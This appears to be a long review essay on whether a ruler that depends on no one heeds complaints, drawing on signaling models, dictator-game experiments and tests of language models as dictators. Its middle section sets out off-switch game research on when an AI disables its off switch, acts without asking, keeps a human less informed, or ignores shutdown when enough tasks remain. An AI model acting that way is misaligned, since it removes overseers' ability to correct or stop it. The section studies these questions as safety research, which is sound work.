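In the bargaining game, the burden of complaining only discouraged people from speaking. When a ruler is unsure whether to believe them, that burden can help the ruler judge their complaints. Suppose losing a river means a loss of 20 for each villager in one group and 2 for each villager in another, and the ruler will return the river to any group that marches to the capital. If the burden of marching is 5 per villager, only the first group marches, so the ruler can infer that the marchers stand to lose more than 5. If the burden is 1, both groups march, and if it is 25, neither does, so in both cases the ruler can't tell which group stands to lose more.

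What citizens give up to send a signal doesn't need to benefit the ruler, and it can be the same for everybody. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses work by Austen-Smith and Banks, who extended Crawford and Sobel's model by adding the option of "burning money", or pure waste. They showed that waste alone can be a credible signal, because people with more to gain from persuading the listener are willing to waste more. A day spent marching is this kind of waste if the ruler has no use for the marchers' labor.

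*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) applies similar reasoning to mass protest. In this model, a political leader takes a cue from the size of the crowd but discounts it, because some extremists march whatever they know about the policy, in order to manipulate the decision. Other extremists stay at home in the hope that the leader will decide without good information. Many moderates also stay at home, because they barely care which policy wins. The leader learns from the activist moderates, who care enough to take the trouble to march but would have stayed at home if their own experience of the policy had been better.

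The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd and changes the policy if the remaining number, the estimate of activist moderates, passes a threshold. Suppose the leader expects 3,000 extremists and has a threshold of 5,000 moderates. A crowd of 10,000 would change the policy, but a crowd of 6,000 would not. The protesters don't need to frighten the leader, but the leader has to be open to persuasion from the start. A threshold exists only if some number of unhappy moderates would make the other policy better by the leader's own objective.

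Lohmann showed that self-interested people may still march, even though each would rather leave protest to others, because they might affect the ruler's decision. Their incentive therefore depends on the ruler paying attention. If people believe the ruler has stopped looking at crowds, moderates stay at home, and the ruler has no reason to start looking again.

### Leaving as evidence

Exit can also be a costly signal. None of these papers deals with emigration, but their reasoning applies to it. Suppose a ruler has taken a valley's river for a gain of 1, has goodwill of 0.05 and wants nothing from the people who live there. One family leaves, giving up a house and a way of life that it values at 25 more than anything it can expect elsewhere. The ruler loses nothing by this, but it learns that the family would have lost more than 25 by staying. If a second family lives in the same way and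 has stayed only because the parents are too old to travel, the ruler can infer that the river is worth about as much to them. It counts a loss of 25 as 1.25, which is more than its gain, so it returns the river.

Exit could not influence this ruler at all in the bargaining models, but it does here because it shows how bad things were. In one way it is better evidence than a protest, because a family that has left for good no longer benefits if the river comes back, and so had little reason to leave just to influence the ruler.

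As Hirschman said, a ruler still learns little from exit about why people left, and the family may have left over a quarrel with neighbors. The departure and a letter naming the river as the problem together give the ruler better evidence than either would alone.

A ruler of the whole world could not learn from departures, because people would have nowhere outside its rule to go and so could not show by leaving that life under it was worse than the alternative. If it governed regions differently, it could still watch people move between them. It could learn about a local water policy this way, but not about a policy that applied everywhere. People could also show how much they minded a policy by going without something, or in the extreme case by going on hunger strike, but they would have to add to their own suffering to do so.

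This is also a loss for a ruler with some goodwill. It might respond by setting aside territory it does not govern and letting people move there. It would then have to leave the territory alone, since people who expected it to follow them would have no reason to go.

### Autocrats who let people complain

Autocrats have reason to want information because they govern through officials who may be lazy or corrupt and can hide the fact. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, modeled a dictator who wants officials to do their jobs and can monitor them in two ways. A secret service reports to the dictator alone, but it may collude with the officials it is supposed to watch, and preventing this is expensive. Free media collect information from many people, which makes it harder to suppress, but they may also help citizens act together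 against the regime.

Egorov and colleagues concluded that free media are less likely to emerge where natural resources are plentiful, because a ruler with oil income has less to gain from good officials. In their model, even a ruler who does not care about the people tolerates criticism of officials, because the ruler is worse off when they fail.

A ruler that nobody can overthrow and that doesn't need its people's labor or taxes risks less than this dictator by letting citizens speak, but it also gains less. It has nothing to fear from citizens acting together, and it has less reason to care how well officials run the schools or collect taxes. It might therefore tolerate free criticism without anybody in power reading it. Only goodwill, or some other aim that depends on how officials behave, would give the ruler a reason to read it.

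Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, used a formal model and the case of China to make a similar argument about street protest. A regime without competitive elections or a free press finds it hard to tell which groups are dangerously unhappy and how local governments are behaving. It can learn both by tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests about narrowly economic matters. In his model, protests are most frequent where discontent is moderate, so a rise in protest need not mean that people have become angrier or that the regime is weakening.

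A ruler with nothing to fear from revolt might still tolerate protests to learn what its local governments are doing. But if it replaced local officials with machines that carried out its instructions exactly, it would have less reason to do so, and the remaining mistakes would be its own. It could then learn from a protest only that its instructions were bad for people, which matters to a ruler that cares about them or whose plans depend on how they are doing.

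### Does surveillance make voice redundant?

Blackwell's reasoning gives a precise test of whether a ruler that can watch everyone still needs complaints. The ruler learns nothing new from a complaint if it could have produced that complaint by adding noise to its own data. River sensors, for example, already measure salt better than any villager can, so a ruler that has them would learn little from letters about salt. Complaints about other harms that instruments can measure will also lose their value as measurement improves.

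Instruments are less good at measuring how much something matters to people. A camera may show that villagers visit the river once a year, but not that they go to scatter the ashes of their dead. The ruler might work this out from other data or by listening to their conversations. What people say at home could even be more believable than a petition, because they aren't trying to persuade the ruler. But once they find out that it is listening, their remarks become messages to it, and the bias in the dam example returns.

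Fear makes this worse because people who expect punishment for complaining may praise the policy even at home. A ruler who watches them can therefore collect a great deal of data and still be misled about what they think.

Complaints can also lead a ruler to investigate an issue. Rasmusen (1993) asked why people send politicians messages that amount to "I want to change your mind very much!", with no argument or direct information about the policy. He answered that they hope to make the politician take the issue more seriously and investigate it, because they believe the facts will support them.

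Surveillance may make this use of voice more valuable. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 policies in force and can check any of them thoroughly, but lacks the resources to check them all. It gains by starting with the ones people complain about. As its surveillance improves, each check takes less effort, and the complainers' bias matters less because the ruler can verify their claims itself. But a check is useful to the ruler only if it thinks the result might change its decision, so a ruler with no goodwill would look only into complaints that might bear on its own plans.

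### Four conditions

Information-only voice can change a policy if the ruler cares enough about what people report, does not already know it, can believe it and receives it. By the goodwill calculation, the ruler cares enough if *wk* is at least 1, but this threshold does not apply if the report bears on some other aim of the ruler's. The off-switch game assumes the first two conditions, because it models an AI that shares people's goals but is uncertain what they are.

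The simple models assume the fourth condition holds, because in them the receiver always hears the message. In a large state, a complaint passes through officials who may be its subject. If five officials handle it in turn and each passes on unwelcome news four times in five, about one complaint in three reaches the ruler. Those that do are a biased selection, since officials are most likely to stop the complaints that would embarrass them. Free media, open protest and letters addressed directly to the ruler all bypass the officials, but somebody has to keep these channels open.

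If complaints about a famine never reach a ruler that depends on its people, the ruler may still learn from missing taxes and empty workshops that something has gone wrong. A ruler that depends on machines or oil instead doesn't get this second warning. Even if it has goodwill and is ready to believe what people tell it, it may mistake their silence for contentment.

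## Models of an AI built to serve people that must decide whether to defer

A well-meaning ruler can still be mistaken about what people want. AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI's only aim is to give a person what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. They ask when such an AI would let her stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, which is negative if the plan would harm her, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

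The off switch gives the human no leverage over the robot. The robot can disable the switch without penalty, and being switched off doesn't hurt it, since it counts only the human's gains and losses. Her objection can therefore influence the robot only by giving it information about *U*, which makes this a pure formal case of information-only voice.

Suppose first that the human never makes a mistake. She allows the plan if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth *U* or 0, whichever is higher. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and stopping on the basis of its average estimate, E[*U*]. The value of deferring is the difference:

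E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This difference is never negative. Whatever *U* turns out to be, the higher of *U* and 0 is at least as good as either one, so its average is at least as good as what the robot could expect from acting or from stopping. The difference is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good but might also be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never hurts a decision maker, which also applied to the ruler reading letters.

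The robot has a reason to leave the switch working only if it believes that the human's decision depends on *U*. If it thought that being switched off was a random event, waiting would only give it a random mixture of acting and stopping, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two.

### When the human can be wrong

Real people make mistakes, and some are poor judges of what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly.

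In a made-up example, the plan is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the human's verdict is wrong with probability *q*. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1). If the robot waits, the human allows a good plan with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*. Waiting is therefore worth 10*p*(1 − *q*) − 10(1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to 10(*p* − *q*). When *p* is at least one half, waiting beats acting only if *q* is below 1 − *p*, the probability that the plan is bad.

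| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Waiting, human never wrong | Waiting, human wrong 1 time in 10 | Waiting pays if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| *p* = 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

The robot's own estimate of how often it would be wrong if it acted is 1 − *p*, and it defers only to someone who is wrong less often than that. If it is 95 percent confident in a plan and a human who errs one time in ten objects, it would still put the odds that the plan is good at about two to one, so it would prefer not to give her the choice.

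This calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so an AI defers less as it becomes more confident, even if that confidence is unjustified. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure of plans that are in fact good only 60 percent of the time. It acts because it expects to get 9, but it gets only 2 on average, while waiting would have yielded 5. The human could have corrected many of its mistakes, but the robot had judged her less reliable than itself.

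Whether an AI should defer also depends on the stakes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derived a general rule that allows the human's error rate, and the size of the gain or loss, to differ between good plans and bad ones. Under this rule, the robot should defer when the harm she would rightly prevent exceeds the benefit she would wrongly block. For the robot with 95 percent confidence, these are 0.45 and 0.95, so it acts. If a bad plan cost 100 instead of 10, the harm prevented would rise to 4.5, and the robot would wait. Even a confident AI can therefore have good reason to ask before doing something that might be disastrous, provided it realizes how bad the outcome could be.

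Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then σ²*r* − |μ|*C*, where *r* measures how closely the human's permission follows *U* and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

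If designers made the robot very uncertain, it would be less useful because it would ignore much of what it had learned about the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more plans to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the model has an important limit because the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn *U* another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. In the example with *p* = 0.6, a robot that could discover the truth alone would get 6, more than the 5 it gets by asking a human who errs one time in ten. An AI that could watch a whole population closely would often be in this position.

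An AI that overruled people for what it took to be their own good would be paternalistic. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfect judges, an AI that works out what they really prefer can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally. But people gain from this only if the AI has understood them correctly, and if it hasn't, they have lost their means of telling it so.

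### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI should sometimes act without asking the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

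| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 stops it, because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a human with version 2.0 lets it go ahead. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The AI makes a small mistake when it runs legacy code on version 2.0, but it gains the +3 on version 1.0 that the human would have blocked for fear of a crash. Waiting also becomes an implicit message that the code is modern, because the human knows the AI asks only in that case.

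If they could talk freely, they would avoid both harmful combinations and average 2. The AI could tell her which code it has and let her decide, or she could tell the AI which version she has and let it decide. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the AI can always defer without any loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and that it never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has observed.

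This implies that if citizens could tell a well-meaning AI everything they knew, it would have no need to let them decide anything. They would lose nothing by this as long as the AI's goals matched theirs, but they would have no veto if those goals diverged.

Between silence and full communication, being able to say a little more can make an AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI may be in any of three situations. Two are rare, and in these the plan could do great harm. In the third, which is common, it could do only a little. If the AI can't send messages, it does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 7.5. Given two possible messages, it can use one for each of the rare situations, so that the human can judge them properly, and act without asking in the common one. The payoff rises to 9.75, although the AI now hardly ever defers. With a third message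 it could label every situation and go back to always waiting. (With the exact payoffs in the paper, the AI could also reach 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for two situations. A slight change to one payoff breaks this tie in favor of acting alone.)

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the AI always waits when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the AI stops asking about one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

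The human benefits from less deference in these examples because she and the AI share the same payoff. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so the measured payoff could rise while she became worse off. They also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, so even an AI that shares her goals might gain by keeping her less informed.

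Sometimes only the AI can see the danger. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, so pulling the item would be worth −840 on average to the operator. She can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of some such hazard and a 70 percent chance of a safe retrieval worth 430, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve. In this model the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot expects her to say yes, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

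The accident would not happen if she understood the question itself as a warning. Tong shows that she may learn this over repeated rounds, either from the robot's requests or from seeing what happens when it acts. People under an AI ruler likewise can't object to harm they don't know about, so asking for their consent does little good unless the AI also tells them what it knows.

### Learning from stated preferences

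In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human express her preferences before the robot makes its proposal. For example, she might compare pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons and proposes a new recipe, which it can make at once, drop, or submit for her approval. She is "boundedly rational" in the sense that she sometimes confuses recipes she likes about equally.

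If the robot is certain of her tastes and knows that she makes mistakes, it never defers. Benavoli and colleagues note that this holds even if its certainty is misplaced. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that used only its single best estimate, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulations illustrate the mathematics and don't show how people would behave, but they suggest that how an AI represents its own knowledge could determine whether anyone can correct it.

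The robot in this model wants whatever is best for the human, so she has no reason to lie, and the bias that kept the farmers below the dam from being precise is zero. But if asking her takes even a little effort, a robot that is certain of her tastes won't defer to her, even if she never makes mistakes, because it expects to learn nothing from her answer.

People can also look less reliable than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider someone who cares about two things, such as speed and safety, but can't say how much of one she would trade for the other. If forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days. The robot treats this as error and has less reason to defer to her. They recommend letting people say that two options are not comparable, which the usual methods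 of training language models on human preferences don't allow. A divided population that had to give a single answer would presumably look even less consistent.

### Deference as an objective of its own

An AI that defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants will defer less as it learns, so some researchers have looked for other reasons for an AI to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a model that includes the off-switch game as a special case. In it, an AI learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants.

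In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) goes further and makes deference the AI's most important objective. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction, including being switched off.) The other objectives, in descending order of importance, are keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task well. Their weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure of deference.

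Suppose deference has a weight of 100, and an AI scores +1 on it for waiting and −1 for acting without asking. The task has a weight of 1 and scores between −10 and 10. Acting without asking would lose the AI 200 points on deference and gain it at most 20 on the task, so it waits however sure it is that the human is wrong.

In the earlier example, where the AI is 95 percent confident and the human errs one time in ten, this AI gets 8.5 by waiting, compared with 9 if it acted immediately. But if its plans are actually good only 60 percent of the time, waiting gets it 5 instead of 2. People therefore lose a little when the AI's confidence is justified, but gain much more when it is overconfident. The surprising effects that Garber and colleagues found also disappear, because the AI waits regardless of who knows what.

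Benavoli and colleagues point out that enough remaining tasks can outweigh even a large fixed penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction. If the penalty were 200 and each task were worth 20, an AI with eleven tasks left would do better by ignoring the instruction. They propose giving the instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of other work could make up for disobeying it. Absolute rules can have absurd results, since an AI with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car at all. But they think a shutdown rule is clear enough to work if the system can safely stop, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot.

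Nayebi also proves that when an AI acts over many steps and has learned its objectives imperfectly, its probability of failure has an upper limit that rises in proportion to the errors. However, his conditions imply that the AI must give a payoff one step later less than a tenth of the weight it gives the same payoff now. Such an AI would be very impatient, whereas Thompson expected an AI that could live indefinitely to be patient.

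Deference also does not guarantee good results. Nayebi shows that an AI can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm if the human approves bad plans. To prove that people benefit on average, he assumes that the human stops the AI whenever she has reason to expect that going ahead would be worse than stopping, and that stopping is itself safe on average. The first assumption is demanding, because the human has to judge every plan the AI submits. She would not have stopped the warehouse robot, for instance, unless it had told her about the bracket.

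Somebody also has to build these objectives into the AI correctly and keep others from changing them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Goodwill and the person at the switch

All these models assume the goodwill that the political models leave out. The robot in the off-switch game has no interests except the human's. Nayebi's AI would defer even if it didn't care about the human's welfare, but only because someone has already made deference its main objective. The ruler in the bargaining game of Clark and colleagues has neither of these reasons to give way.

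Suppose we change the worked example so that the AI gains 1 for itself whenever it carries out the plan, and gives the human's gains and losses a weight of *w*. The plan is good for her with probability 0.6, and she never makes mistakes. If *w* is 0.2, acting is worth 1.4 to the AI and waiting is worth 1.8, so it waits. If *w* is 0.05, acting is worth 1.1 and waiting only 0.9, so it acts. The two options are equal when *w* is 0.1, which is also the threshold for a ruler deciding whether to drop a policy that benefits the ruler by 1 and harms its citizens by 10.

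Below that threshold, making the AI less certain about what she wants doesn't help. The AI would carry out the plan even if it knew she would object, so her objection can only get in its way. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar point about an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference with no corrective value, which gives it a reason to avoid the off switch.

The models also have only one human, who knows what she wants or at least has consistent preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could stand for all of humanity, but people disagree with one another, and the models include no rule for whose objection should count. If a dictator holds the switch, an AI that always defers is a force that never refuses orders, and citizens can influence it only by persuading the dictator.

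## Laboratory games in which a powerless person may ask

Economists can reproduce the position of citizens without leverage in a laboratory experiment called the dictator game. The experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10 and lets her divide it with a stranger, who must take whatever she gives. The two usually play once and never learn each other's identity. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, report that dictators in earlier experiments gave away 20 to 30 percent on average.

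Suppose the recipient may send a message before the dictator decides. He can't refuse her offer, leave, retaliate or damage her reputation. In the related ultimatum game he could refuse, which would leave both players with nothing. Every dollar he gains comes from her, so if they care only about money, cheap-talk theory predicts that she will ignore him. Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2004) point out in *Voice Matters in a Dictator Game* that the usual economic models of fairness make the same prediction. A dictator who wants a fair division can work one out for herself, and the recipient's request doesn't change what either of them would get from it.

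### Who may speak

Andreoni and Rao (2011), in *The power of asking*, tested the effect of asking with 238 people, who each played two rounds with different partners. The groups differed in who could write to whom. Recipients who could write also requested a specific amount.

| Who could write | Average share the dictator gave |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% |
| Only the dictator | 6% |
| Only the recipient | 24% |
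| The recipient, then the dictator | 30% |
| The dictator, then the recipient | 27% |

The evidence is weakest for the case closest to a petition, in which only the recipient could write. That group had just 20 dictators. They gave 24 percent, compared with 15 percent in the silent group, but the difference was statistically significant only when Andreoni and Rao left out requests for more than half. The groups in which both sides wrote gave clearly more than the silent group.

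Dictators who could send a message but not receive a reply were the most selfish. About 39 percent of their messages expressed remorse, often just "I'm sorry", and 3 percent mentioned fairness. Andreoni and Rao suspect that apologizing made it easier to keep the money.

Most recipients asked for exactly half, and they received 33 percent on average. Those who asked for more than half received 15 percent, about the same as people who had no chance to ask.

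### How much to ask for

Yamamori and colleagues let recipients make a request with a number but no words. They studied 39 pairs of students at the University of Tokyo, and each pair had 1,000 yen to divide. The recipient could name the smallest amount he was willing to receive, in steps of 100 yen, or say nothing. Each dictator wrote down in advance what she would give in response to every possible request, which shows how the same person treats a modest request and a greedy one. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual choices, which the working paper lists in full.

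| Request (yen) | Median offer | Average offer | Dictators who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 126 | 69% |
| 200 | 200 | 156 | 26% |
| 500 | 400 | 315 | 26% |
| 700 | 300 | 238 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 172 | 64% |

The dictators fell into three types. Nine gave nothing, or almost nothing, whatever the request. Sixteen typically met requests for up to half, but cut their offers when the recipient asked for more. The other fourteen also met requests for up to half, and mostly still gave about half when he asked for more. Yamamori and colleagues add in the published version (2007) that no dictator who cared about the recipient ignored his request.

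Asking for too little was also a mistake, because only three of the 39 dictators would have given more than 200 yen to someone who asked for 200.

The method may exaggerate the effect. A dictator who has to fill in an answer for every possible request may feel that her answers should differ, and Yamamori and colleagues accept that she might respond differently to a single real request. A recipient who could have asked but didn't may also seem not to mind getting nothing, so his silence is not quite the same as having no voice.

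### What to say

In Andreoni and Rao's experiment, the wording of a request made no measurable difference once they accounted for the amount requested. Bruttel, Stolley and Utikal (2019) studied wording in *Getting a Yes*, with a larger sample and no numerical requests. Their 126 dictators each had 50 points, worth €10, and were paired with recipients who had 20. A dictator could give up 10 points to raise the recipient's total by 20, leaving both with 40.

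Dictators gave something in 31 percent of cases in the first round, when there were no messages, and in 48 percent of cases afterwards. Since the round without messages always came first, some of this increase may not be due to the messages. Differences in how dictators responded to different messages are better evidence, because each dictator read messages from many recipients.

Independent raters sorted the messages by content. A message that all of them found funny was about 12 percentage points more likely to succeed than one none of them found funny. Explaining why the money was needed added about 11 points. Longer messages and smileys helped, and spelling mistakes hurt. There was no detectable effect from appeals to decency, the word "please", or the argument that giving would make the two payoffs equal. Reminding dictators of their power and responsibility worked well on women but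 not on men. Some dictators said afterwards that they disliked messages that begged for pity or told them what to do. Twenty-four dictators never gave anything.

### News, empathy and discomfort

A recipient's message can tell the dictator something she didn't know, such as that he can't pay his rent. But messages that make her laugh also work, even when they tell her nothing about his needs, so new information can't be the only reason that messages work.

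Other results suggest that learning from the recipient's message isn't even the main reason dictators give more. When Andreoni and Rao's dictators wrote first but knew a reply was coming, they proposed giving 26 percent, compared with the 6 percent they gave when no reply was possible. Langenbach (2014), in *The values of ex-ante and ex-post communication in dictator games*, found that a recipient's message raised giving as much when he wrote it after the dictator's decision as when he wrote it before. The dictator can't have learned anything from a message that didn't exist yet. In Brook and Servátka (2015), *The Anticipatory Effect of Nonverbal Communication on Generosity*, recipients could respond to the division by drawing an emoticon, and even this prospect discouraged selfishness.

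Andreoni and Rao think requests work through empathy, by making the dictator consider the recipient's position, which she would otherwise avoid. To test this, they had another 40 people fill in forms for both roles before finding out which one they would play. In this version, dictators who could write but not get a reply gave 22 percent, compared with 6 percent before. Writing a request that nobody would read had about as much effect as receiving one.

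This could also be a matter of consistency, since it is awkward to ask one stranger for half and then give another nothing. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, tried to raise empathy directly by asking some of their 474 dictators to take the recipient's perspective. All the dictators then chose between keeping €8 of €10 and splitting it equally. The exercise made dictators feel more empathy, but they were no more generous. Other attempts to induce empathy have had mixed results, according to the literature review in *The effect of conversation on altruism*. Empathy may well matter, but this evidence suggests that feeling more of it is not enough to make people more generous.

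There is stronger evidence that people find refusing uncomfortable. Dana and colleagues let dictators decide how to divide $10 with a recipient, then surprised them with another option. They could take $9 and leave, and the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide. A selfish dictator could do better by keeping $10, and a kind one could keep $9 and give away $1. Yet a third of the dictators took the $9 and left, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something. Only one in 24 did so when the recipient was never going to know about the game anyway.

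Dana and colleagues describe such people with a simple formula. A dictator with $10 who gives *m* gets a payoff of

10 − *m* − *a*|*μ* − *m*|

where *μ* is what she thinks the recipient expects and *a* is how much she minds disappointing him. Suppose he expects $5. If *a* is above 1, she gives him $5. If *a* is 0.5, she gives nothing, but her discomfort lowers her payoff from 10 to 7.5. In both cases she would rather take $9 and have him expect nothing. Only a dictator with *a* below 0.2 would stay and keep the $10.

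People who give for this reason also have a reason to avoid being asked. Bruttel and colleagues describe a field experiment in which fundraisers stood at the doors of a supermarket. Donations rose when the fundraisers spoke to shoppers instead of standing silently, but some shoppers then went to another door. Dana and colleagues recount an older study in which a stranger who sounded Black telephoned white Americans, said he had dialed the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but more likely to hang up before he could ask.

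The economist Zachary Grossman found that some people will even pay not to know how their choice affects somebody else. Whether people stay ignorant depends heavily on the default. Andreoni and Rao cite results of his in which about half of the dictators stayed ignorant when ignorance was the default, but only 3 percent did when the information would appear unless they declined it.

### A ruler without human feelings

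News changes an optimizing ruler's estimate of the facts, empathy would have to change its goodwill, *w*, at the moment somebody asks, and discomfort adds a penalty for refusing. In that sense, a human recipient has some power even though he cannot punish anyone, because his request makes refusing unpleasant.

The information in a request is the only part sure to matter to a ruler that doesn't share human feelings. When a dollar is worth the same to both players, the threshold for giving is still *w* = 1, and a request for half doesn't change it. In the game of Bruttel and colleagues, giving up 10 points provides the recipient with 20, so *w* = 0.5 is enough without any message. A ruler with *w* = 0.2 would give there only if it believed that each point did the recipient at least 2.5 times as much good as it did the ruler, and a believable account of the recipient's need could persuade it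 of that. Jokes, smileys and careful spelling would achieve nothing, except perhaps as evidence of how much the recipient wanted the money.

Saying what you think is fair can also leave you with less. In *Fairness and persuasion* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2016), two people earned 2,000 points by counting zeros in tables, and one of them did most of the work. A third person, who received a fixed payment, then divided the points between them. The harder worker received 1,165 points on average when he could first say what he thought was fair, and 1,271 when he couldn't. The people dividing the points mostly ignored requests for more than they already thought fair, but they often followed requests for less. With nothing to gain from the division themselves, they seem to have used his opinion mainly to find out how little would satisfy him.

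An AI ruler would respond to empathy or discomfort only if something in its objective worked the same way. Designers could in principle give an AI a dislike of refusing people, and language models may have picked up something similar from human writing, though only tests on the models can show whether they have. But a ruler that disliked refusing would also have a reason to stop people from asking. Blackwell's rule that free information never hurts a decision-maker does not apply here, because hearing a request may force this ruler into a refusal it dislikes.

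### From ten dollars to a country

The sums in these experiments are small. A dictator in Bruttel and colleagues' game gave up €2 to help someone, which is weak evidence about whether a ruler would give up a dam or a mine.

The dictators also could not take anything from the recipient, as real rulers nearly always can. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) gave dictators €15 and recipients €5. Of the dictators who could only give, 64 percent did so, compared with 42 percent of those who could also take up to €3. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, though earlier studies found the same pattern. Nobody sent messages in this experiment, so it can't show whether asking would have restrained the dictators.

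A ruler also hears complaints for years, while most of these dictators heard one or two. Repeated complaints could make people less responsive to them. In *Gender differences in dictator giving*, participants who had been in experiments before gave much less. But the dictators in the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues became slightly more generous over a session of only about 45 minutes.

Outside the laboratory, the dictators were the recipients' equals. Most were students, and chance had made them dictators, so they could easily imagine being recipients. A permanent ruler has never been in the recipient's position. *Effect of Socioeconomic Status on Altruistic Behavior in Chinese Middle School Students* found that better-off students shared less, though this is only a correlation. They shared more with poor recipients than with rich ones, so social distance does not necessarily make people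 indifferent to need.

Finally, an experimenter was looking on, and dictators may have wanted to make a good impression. In *Non-reciprocal altruism in dictator games*, Johannesson and Persson (2000) used a double-blind procedure, meant to hide each person's choice even from the experimenters. About a third of the dictators still gave something to a recipient drawn at random from the Swedish population. But no recipient had asked them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking works when nobody is watching. In games that allow messages, the experimenter also makes sure that every message reaches the dictator, whereas a real ruler can refuse to read petitions.

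## Tests of language models as the party with the power

Researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the dictator since at least 2023. They usually tell the model that it has some money and ask how much it will give to another participant.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of this task and ran each one ten times on eight models, normally with $10 to divide. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. Models that departed from an equal split mostly gave away more than half, as Grok, Gemini and Llama often did. Only Qwen showed much tendency to keep the larger share.

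Some of this generosity depended on trivial details. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". Several models also became more generous when Einwiller and colleagues replaced a one-line system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) with the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot.

Changing one word in a prompt can greatly change how much a model gives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave 46 percent by default. It gave 49 percent when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous". They also identified how the model's internal activity differed between those two prompts. Adding this difference while the model answered a neutral prompt moved its gifts towards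 half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. In this model, at least, others can adjust its generosity, so people under such a ruler would depend on whoever writes its instructions or can reach its internal workings.

None of these models could spend the money it kept, whereas people who played the dictator took theirs home. A model's choice to split the money equally is therefore weak evidence that it would give up something it needed for its plans.

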